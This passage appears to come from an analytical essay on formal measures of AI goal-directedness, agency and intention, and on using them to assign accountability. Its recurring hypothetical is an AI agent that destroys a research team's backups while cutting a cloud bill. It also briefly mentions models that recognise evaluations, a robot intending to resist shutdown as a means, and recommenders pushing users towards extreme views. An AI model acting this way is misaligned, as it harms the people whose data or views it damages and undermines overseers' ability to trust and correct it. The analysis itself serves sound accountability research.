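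MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner and wind that sometimes pushed the system towards the cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and computed an optimal policy for each width. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 nats to 18.9 because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes doing well weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. The score with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 35 nats. With the one-square goal it was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the actual reward, so the search had apparently missed a better utility function.

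Because MEG compares a goal's predictions only with chance, a simple reflex can get the top score. A mouse with a single rule, "move towards the smell", scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that plans. The score also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal is defined as taking the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

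### Objections from mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first consider a mouse whose cheese has been removed. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random seems to count as pursuing it. By the same reasoning, any agent seems to count as pursuing anything beyond its reach.

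MacDermott and colleagues already answer this in the original paper by proving that MEG is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. All policies then achieve the same utility, so the most random of them is uniform guessing, which doesn't beat chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may also resolve the case of a stone that supposedly craves cheese. They reply that zero is also the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally directed at cheese. But it would be just as accurate to call them equally undirected. A zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, not that the system lacks it.

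Rajcic and Søgaard's next case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on how one models the situation, since the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. That is true on either model, so the score is again zero. The drawback is that if the backups in the cloud-bill case had been due for automatic deletion anyway, MEG would be zero for the goal of destroying them, even if the agent had written in its notes that this was its aim.

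The objection about levels of detail is harder to answer. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The grid with the cliff shows that this is a real problem for the measure, because the highest-scoring goal is not always the one a system's designers gave it. With the four-square goal, the policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was computed to maximise and 35.4 for a utility function found by the search. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

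Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. The causal models behind MEG do not allow loops of influence. Modelling each turn separately removes some loops, because a decision can respond only to earlier ones, but working out the best move still requires a model of how the other mouse chooses. Methods from game theory can supply one, but the computation they require grows exponentially. The original MEG paper does not address this problem, which matters for companies that run many agents together.

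Rajcic and Søgaard disagree with MacDermott and colleagues less than the title of their critique suggests. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a modelling framework, and they are open to using such scores as practical tools if the assumptions are stated. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Observers who agree on the utility function, the variables and the environment should get the same number, but the mathematics does not determine those choices.

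### Why behaviour leaves goals open

Even if a goal predicts behaviour perfectly, a different goal might predict it equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, has dealt with this problem since it began. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that several reward functions can lead to exactly the same policy. They add that any inference needs a model of how the system turns rewards into behaviour, and that in practice this model will be at least partly wrong.

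Some of this ambiguity is harmless; for example, doubling every reward changes no decision. More data reduces some of it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how combining behaviour from several tasks does so. Extra assumptions can remove it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the reward can be identified exactly if one knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that experiments can in principle identify the goal of a perfectly optimal system if the experimenter controls its environment. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions, and add that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks the ability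 rather than the goal.

The problem is worse if the system may be irrational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. It proves that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns the first into the second. A mouse that always reaches the cheese may want cheese and choose well. It may also hate cheese and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing and go to the cheese regardless. More observation cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

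Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description, and the explanation that the mouse wants nothing is among the simplest. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality that observation cannot supply. The same ambiguity explains why MEG gives equal scores to finding and avoiding the cheese. People usually resolve it without noticing, by assuming that mice are reasonably good at getting what they want.

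McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) find in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has at least one description in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. As with Dennett's lectern, such a description means little unless it helps predict the system's behaviour.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a competent system with a known goal can be unpredictable in new conditions. They assume that an AI has a model of the world, chooses the best action according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI is then given patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. On one model of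 the disease, treatment 1 would work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. On another, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both models fit the training data perfectly, so an observer who knows the AI's goal and all of its past behaviour still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Observing an AI in more environments narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. An observer also can never conclude from behaviour alone that an AI "intends" to be unfair, in the sense that its own model predicts a different utility for the same person in a different group. Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. If 90 of 100 patients would recover under the usual treatment and 60 under the chosen one, then between 30 and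 40 of them would have recovered under the usual treatment but don't under the chosen one, and an AI with an accurate model would believe this too.

These measurements assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual conditions for identifying a model's goals no longer hold when the model can recognise an evaluation and the evaluators see only a limited number of interactions.

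### A high score and one harmful act

Suppose the cloud-bill agent made 40 choices between a cheaper and a more expensive option, with the same saving at stake each time, and took the cheaper one 38 times. Its MEG for cutting costs would be about 19.8 nats, which favours that goal over chance by roughly 400 million to one. If it had left the backups alone, it would have taken the cheaper option 37 times and scored 17.1 nats, with odds of about 26 million to one. Both scores favour the cost-cutting goal, because MEG measures the pattern across all 40 choices and depends very little on the one that caused the harm.

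For the goal of destroying the research team's data, only the choice about the backups counts, because the other 39 choices could not affect that data. A single choice between two options can score at most 0.69 nats, a factor of two. If the agent had picked the backups out of 50 storage volumes, the maximum would be 3.9 nats, a factor of 50. But if the backups were the most expensive volume, an agent that only wanted to save the most money would have made the same pick.

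A high score also doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing something as an end or as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through some intermediate step, it scores at least as high for that step as for the outcome. For example, if an agent can lower a storage bill only by deleting files, it would score at least as high for controlling which files exist as for lowering the bill. If every such saving also destroyed data, past behaviour can't show whether the agent also aimed to destroy it. To find out, one would have to see what the agent does when it can make the same saving and keep a copy.

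The score may be more useful for judging what people could have expected. An engineer who knew that the agent took the cheaper option 95% of the time had good reason to expect it to delete expensive files unless something stopped it. This matters for the engineer's accountability whether or not the agent intended the loss.

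## Testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had other effects

Past behaviour could not show whether the cloud-bill agent's goal was to delete the research team's data or only to lower the bill, because deleting the files did both. An experimenter could test this by changing what deletion does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

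A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes this test, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that methods that consider only a system's actual behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, may wrongly count the rock as an agent.

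### Changes before and after the policy

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. For example, to work out what happens if a sprinkler is turned on, one replaces the sprinkler's equation with "on" and calculates the variables it affects, directly or indirectly.

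*Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to make his grass green. If someone replaces his lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, and he knows this, he will probably water less. A causal model with only ordinary variables leaves out this adaptation. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The grass's mechanism is how it responds to different amounts of water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy. The model shows his adaptation as an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy.

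Mr Jones can adapt only to changes he knows about when he chooses his policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls these pre-policy interventions, and changes made after the choice post-policy interventions. Suppose a neighbour secretly dyes the lawn green after Mr Jones has set the timer. The sprinkler still runs, but this doesn't show that he is indifferent to the colour of his grass. To test whether he waters for the sake of the colour, one has to change the grass and tell him before he sets the timer.

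### The mouse on the ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

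Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The two values swap. A mouse that knows about the change and starts going left passes the test, while one that keeps going right fails it and now gets the cheese 30% of the time.

| Moves as it chose | Cheese on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
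|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 58% | 42% |

In the fourth row, both the ice and the cheese have changed, and the changes cancel out. A mouse that wants the cheese should still go right, so this row can help identify a mouse that turns round whenever anything changes. In the last row, the ice is more slippery than at first, but right is still the better choice, so a mouse that doesn't react to this change has not failed.

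### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for finding the agents in a system when they aren't known in advance. The experimenter first holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other changes. Repeating this for every pair of variables, including the mechanisms, shows which ones directly affect which others.

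The next step separates ends from means. The mouse's policy responds both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese tends to be. Suppose the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse knows this. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter also removes all effects of the mouse's choice. If the policy still responded to changes in the world, it would be responding for some reason other than the effects of the choice.

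The procedure labels a variable a decision if its mechanism passes these checks. It labels a variable a utility if a decision's mechanism responds to it for its own sake, and it assigns decisions and utilities connected in this way to the same agent.

The proof that this finds the correct structure needs five assumptions. The two most demanding are that agents choose the best policy after every possible change, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The other three rule out agents that switch between equally good policies for no reason, variables that respond like decisions but aren't, and agents whose decisions and goals don't form separate groups. With weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions.

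The assumption about separate groups fails when a robot assists a human whose goal it shares, and the procedure then treats the two as one agent. It would also merge an engineer and an AI agent that both cared only about the cloud bill, which would not help divide accountability between them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) deliberately looks for such groups, and treats several systems as one agent if doing so helps predict what the group does.

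### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, so the thermostat turns the heater on. The room cools to 17 degrees, and the thermostat leaves the heater on. It does not adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. The thermostat together with its creation process does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

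The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that earn reward. After training, developers freeze the network's weights, and the policy no longer adapts if its actions start to have other effects. Retraining it in the changed world would produce a different policy. So the training process is an agent under the definition, but the policy it produces generally isn't.

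In the comments on a blog post about *Discovering Agents*, one of the paper's authors writes that a thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". They also see a spinal reflex as reflecting a decision by evolution, and suggest the term "proper agents" for systems that can adapt without going through evolution, design or training again. Humans would qualify, but an ant probably wouldn't. Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't depend on how a system was created, so it gives the same answer for two identical machines even if an engineer designed one and the other formed by chance.

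The thermostat result matters for accountability because it shows where an action's consequences influenced what happened. But passing the test does not make something accountable. Evolution and training runs both pass it, yet a training run can neither explain itself nor pay for damage. Investigators can instead question the people who chose the reward and the training environment.

A training run also adapts only to the effects that actions have in training. Suppose a developer trains an agent to cut storage costs in simulated firms where nobody ever needs a deleted file. Training would produce the same policy whether or not real deletions destroyed valuable data. Only the developer could have taken that loss into account, by changing the simulation. The loss therefore looks more like a result of carelessness than like something the system aimed at.

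A creation process can also adapt to effects that the designers meant to exclude. Kenton and colleagues discuss a content recommender that might learn to push users towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. To prevent this, the designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for actual clicks. But if they built that model from past click data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the data, the model and eventually the system's policy. The system would therefore be adapting to its own influence on people's opinions, although an earlier analysis had judged the design safe.

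### Adapting without new weights

A language model agent usually has frozen weights too, but its context changes at every step. An engineer can tell an agent that prices have changed, but has no way to tell a thermostat that the heater now cools the room. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the highest of Dennett's four levels of adaptation, learning from others, partly because users can teach them through the prompt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) calls this contextual adaptation, because the model's parameters stay the same.

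Keeping past attempts in a model's context can greatly improve its performance on related tasks. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on sequences of related tasks, such as fixing problems in one code repository. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no record of earlier tasks, and 49.4% with the best method of keeping past attempts in its context. Updating the weights as well raised the success rate only to 51.6%. However, the model with past attempts in its context often skipped inspecting the current task, which could make it miss a change.

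Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, come closer to Kenton and colleagues' test. They took computer tasks that an agent had solved, found an assumption behind each solution, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and made it false while keeping the task solvable. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when nobody told them about the change. Telling them exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered an average of 71.7% of the loss. This second condition better matches a pre-policy intervention.

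Models that recognised a change did not always adapt to it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) is a closer parallel to the cloud bill. Its agents had to complete travel-planning tasks at the lowest total cost, while the costs of their tools sometimes changed without notice. GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence in less than 75% of the hardest cases with fixed costs, and in about 35% when costs changed. Newer models may do better, and an agent that misses the cheapest sequence may still be responding to costs.

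Some language model agents can therefore pass the test for some changes without retraining, if they learn in context that their actions have different effects and act accordingly. But whether an agent passes also depends on what one calls its policy. The rule from everything in its context to its next output stays fixed, while the rule from the state of the firm's servers to its next command can change when it reads a message. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one decides to count. For accountability, the rule about the servers seems more relevant, because an engineer can influence it during the job.

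Passing the test does not show that the goal is the system's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective, and finds no experiment on deception that establishes this for a language model. When researchers supply an objective, the training and the input are enough to explain the behaviour. The cloud-bill agent likewise got its goal from the engineer. But a bookkeeper gets goals from an employer and is still an agent, so where a goal comes from may matter more for dividing accountability than for deciding whether something is an agent.

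### Changing the effects in the cloud-bill case

Suppose an investigator repeatedly restarts the cloud-bill agent from its log on day nine, and the agent nearly always deletes the backups. The investigator then makes one change at a time and tells the agent about each change.

| Change | If deletions become rare | If deletions continue |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has prepaid for the storage, so deleting it saves nothing | The agent was deleting to save money | It was deleting for some other reason, or out of routine |
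| A free archive offers the same saving and keeps the files | Destroying the data was not its aim | It may want the data gone, or may just stick to its plan |
| The agent learns that no other copy exists | It takes the loss into account when it knows about it | The loss makes little difference to its choice |
| The handbook page is back in its context | Losing the page from the context made the difference | The rule has little influence on it |

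If the investigator changed the billing without telling the agent, the agent would probably still delete the backups, and this would show nothing about its reasons.

The last row is the most useful for deciding whose decisions to examine. If restoring the page stops the deletions, the inquiry should turn to whoever designed the harness to summarise old logs. If it doesn't, the model's training and the engineer's instruction become more important. A script that deletes anything unread for 90 days would keep deleting in all four rows. It fails the test on its own, but the engineer who wrote it would probably have written a different script after learning about the backups.

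Even counting deletions takes some judgement. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) note that a language model agent's actions are often implicit in the text it produces, and they compare actions by their high-level features instead of word by word. Many different commands can delete the same files, so the investigator could record whether the files still exist and whether the agent asked anyone first.

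### The choice of variables and boundaries

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that the test's result depends on which variables the model includes. A blueprint determines how the thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the goal if it omits the readings.

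If a model omits a decision, the procedure labels the things that decision directly affects as decisions instead. A company could therefore make its product look like the decision-maker by leaving its own design choices out of the model. In the cloud-bill case, the model should include the engineer's instruction, the grant of administrator access, the design of the harness and the deletion.

Abel and colleagues extend this point to agency as a whole. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a frame, a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. They illustrate the boundary condition with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can be treated as part of the person or part of the surroundings. They also note that even a broken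 thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though they support this with a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. "Arbitrary" seems too strong if it means that every frame is equally good for every purpose. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but traffic courts can easily measure it relative to the road. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis. For an inquiry into harm, a sensible frame would include the points at which someone could have prevented it.

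The division between mechanisms and ordinary variables is also disputed. In the comments on the blog post, Roman Leventov objects that agents capable of reflection can change their policy in response to a single event. A language model agent seems to do this when it reads an unexpected message halfway through a job, which makes it harder to separate changes made before the policy is set from changes made after. Replying to a similar objection, one of the paper's authors says that repeated situations provide a natural division. A change that applies in every round is a change to a mechanism, while a change in one round affects only an ordinary variable.

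### Rerunning a long deployment

Jobs that last for days rarely repeat in the same form. An investigator can restart an agent from a log, but prices may have changed, people may remember what happened the first time, and the seller may have replaced the model. Repeating the first nine days of the cloud-bill job 100 times would take 900 days of agent time for each condition. The full discovery procedure could need 5,120 conditions (10 × 2<sup>9</sup>) for five ordinary variables and five mechanisms with only two settings each, though Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods.

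A simulation of the firm would be cheaper, but it might not show how the agent behaves in a real job. Singh and colleagues warn that their results do not show that systems adapt reliably in very long tasks or open-ended deployment. Telling the agent about a change can also affect it in unintended ways. For example, telling it that no other copy of the files exists also suggests that someone wants to keep them. The investigator could check for this in a separate set of runs by giving the agent an equally prominent but irrelevant fact, such as the city where the files are stored.

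*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions to cases where the engineer knows about a change and the agent doesn't. It does this by letting each agent respond only to the changes it can see.

In the blog discussion, one of the original paper's authors says that its main value is that someone could run the experiment in principle, which makes claims about agency more precise. An inquiry into a particular loss needs an experiment that can be run in practice. If the firm had saved the agent's context and storage state just before the deletion, and still had access to the same model, an investigator could make the comparisons in the table without repeating the first eight days.

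## Defining what a system intends by a particular act

If the cloud-bill agent stopped deleting backups once it learned of a free archive, destroying the data was probably not its aim. That inference depends on what it means to intend one result of an act and not another, which several researchers have tried to define precisely enough to calculate.

### Means and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. The insurance money is his end, and burning the garage is his means to it. The loss of the car is a side effect that he foresees but does not intend.

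People don't necessarily intend everything they know will follow from what they intend. Logicians call this the problem of side-effects. Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may know that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a person can intend one result without intending another even when he knows the two always occur together. In their example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment lowers the chance to 50%. He intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance, but not to lose them with a 50% chance. They explain the difference by what he can control, since he can bring about the improvement but can do nothing about the remaining risk.

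Proof that an AI agent foresaw a loss would not be enough to show that it intended the loss, because an investigator would also have to know why the agent chose the act.

### Holding a result fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work, has a utility function, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To test whether the agent intended a result, they fix the result at the value the act would give it, whichever act the agent chooses. If some alternative is then at least as good as the original act, the agent intended to affect the result.

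In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is 10%, planting the bomb has an expected value of 80, and not planting it is worth 0. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 100 and Louis wouldn't plant it, so he intended to kill Rufus. If Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would still be worth 0 and Louis would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

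Now suppose Louis gains 50 from each death. If one death is guaranteed whatever he does, not planting the bomb is worth only 50, so he still plants it, and the simple test implies he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow several results to be fixed together, and look for the smallest set that removes the reason for the act. If both deaths are guaranteed, not planting the bomb is worth 100 and Louis has no reason to plant it, so he intended both.

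They also require an intended outcome to be the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails and the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend the death.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on how finely the model divides events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

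### Blame for unintended harm

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention. They compare the act with each alternative and take the highest value of:

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

Here δ is how much the act raised the probability of the harm compared with the alternative, or zero if it did not raise it. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives cost less weight.

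Suppose deleting the backups created a 30% chance that the research team would lose something it needed. Asking the team first would have reduced this to 2% at a cost of 1. Leaving the backups alone would have reduced it to zero at a cost of 6, because the agent would have missed its target. With N = 10, comparing deletion with asking gives 0.28 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25, and comparing it with leaving the backups alone gives 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. The degree of blameworthiness is the larger of the two, 0.25.

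The formula can use the probabilities an agent should have had instead of the ones it did have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a lazy doctor this way if he prescribed a drug without reading the warnings. By the same reasoning, investigators could judge the deletion in light of the handbook page even if that page was no longer in the agent's context. They could also apply the formula to the engineer by comparing administrator access with narrower permissions.

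The formula gives each member of a ten-person firing squad zero blameworthiness if each is certain that the others will shoot, because no single shot then changes the probability of death. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds this unacceptable. He holds an agent responsible if it caused the outcome and could have lowered its own chance of causing it without making the outcome more likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say of similar cases that such certainty is unrealistic, and suggest assessing the group as a single agent before dividing the blame. The same problem would arise if a firm ran several clean-up agents on the same storage and each expected the others to delete the files.

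### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and his co-authors build on this work. In their informal version, an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that other action just as good. The formal condition is:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in circumstances W]

The left side is the expected utility of the policy the agent followed, π. The right side is the expected utility of an alternative policy, π′, if the outcomes in a set Y were the same, in circumstances W, as they would have been under π. Y must include the outcome in question, and no smaller Y or W may satisfy the condition.

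Suppose Bob burns down his garage, which is worth $20,000, and collects $50,000 in insurance, for a gain of $30,000. The fire also destroys Alice's car. If the payment were guaranteed whether or not he lit the fire, he would gain more by leaving the garage standing ($50,000), so he would not light it. This shows that he intended to get the payment. If only the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, leaving the garage standing would gain him nothing and he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

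Ward and colleagues fix a problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition by restricting which circumstances count. For example, suppose an algorithm recommends videos and is rewarded when people watch them. Its reward is even higher when users fall asleep with the app running, though it has no influence over whether they do. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues count only the circumstances in which the recommendation makes a difference. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world.

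The definition also covers means. A robot that has to fetch coffee may need to get beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off. It intends each necessary step, because it wouldn't need to take that step if the result were already guaranteed. So a system can intend to stay switched on even if nobody gave it that goal. The definition excludes side effects, however certain they are, whereas the law sometimes treats nearly certain ones as intended.

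### Early tests on a game player and GPT-4

An AI system's utilities and beliefs are hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. They guarantee an outcome and check whether the system changes its policy. This test resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. The two definitions agree if the system always chooses the best policy after a change and switches only when it gains from switching.

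They first applied this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One system had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the system kept heading for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A system that had trained with coins in many places changed its route, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

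Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the behavioural definition, it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple.

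A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it changed its behaviour once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm, either of which would go beyond guaranteeing that the user knew how to make explosives.

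These demonstrations used single conversations and did not measure rates, so they provide little evidence about current models. But the difficulty with the third case applies to any model that reacts to wording.

### Best, worst and actual chances

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a measure for investigating harm after it has happened. It requires a model that lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability of each next state. From a given state, an investigator calculates three chances of reaching the harmful outcome:

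- P_max, under the policy that makes the outcome most likely
- P_min, under the policy that makes it least likely
- P_ag, under the system's actual policy

The intention quotient shows where the actual chance lies between the two extremes:

(P_ag − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

If the chances are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A high quotient is evidence that the system was trying to reach the outcome, and a low one is evidence that it was not.

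The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between P_max and P_min, which is 0.8 here. Cano Córdoba calls this gap "agency", meaning how much the system could affect the outcome. If P_max is 0.52, P_min is 0.50 and P_ag is 0.515, the quotient is again 0.75, but the system could hardly affect the outcome, so it could have acted this way for almost any reason. The quotient is also more sensitive to small changes in P_ag. Lowering P_ag by one percentage point would reduce this quotient to 0.25, but would reduce the quotient in the first example only to about 0.74. The method therefore gives more weight to states with larger gaps when it combines several states.

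Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The quotient was 0.73, but the average gap was only 0.18, well below the 0.5 he required for a verdict. He then varied how slippery the road was, whether the truck blocked the view, and how readily the pedestrian stepped out. He counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, and compared three drivers:

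| Driver's design | Scenarios | Average gap | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intention |

The verdicts match the drivers' designs, but he built the drivers himself and the model had only about 120,000 states. He calls the thresholds arbitrary and suggests setting them to match the standard of proof in each kind of case.

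### Did the agent intend to destroy the backups?

Suppose that reaching the 30% cut is worth 10 to the cloud-bill agent and that it counts the loss of the data as −2. Deleting the backups is worth 8, and leaving them alone is worth 0. For this simple choice, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and Ward and colleagues' definition give the same answers:

| Result | Value of leaving the backups alone if the result happened anyway | Intended? |
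|---|---|---|
| The firm reaches the 30% cut | 10 | Yes, as the end |
| The files leave the paid storage | 8 | Yes, as a means |
| The research team's data no longer exists | −2 | No, it is a side effect |

As with the trolley, the last answer depends on treating the removal of the files and the loss of the data as separate results. If the agent's model of the world had a single variable for both, destroying the data would be a means to the saving. Separating them seems right if the agent knew it could move files to an archive. If it had no notion that a file could leave storage without being lost, the single variable may be more accurate.

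The answers in the table would be the same if the agent placed no value on the data, so calling the loss a side effect does not mean that the agent cared about it. The definitions distinguish an agent that wants to destroy data from one that is indifferent to losing it, but they don't distinguish an indifferent agent from a reluctant one.

The intention quotient could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the agent destroys the data in 93% of reruns, while the best policy for destroying it would do so 98% of the time and the best policy for protecting it would still destroy it 2% of the time. The quotient for destroying the data is (0.93 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), or about 0.95, and the gap between the two policies is wide. But like MEG, the quotient can't distinguish wanting to save money from wanting the data gone unless the scenarios include a way to save money and keep the files. If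 the agent destroyed the data only 10% of the time when a free archive was available, and the rates for the two policies stayed the same, the quotient would fall to about 0.08.

### World models, alternatives and mistakes

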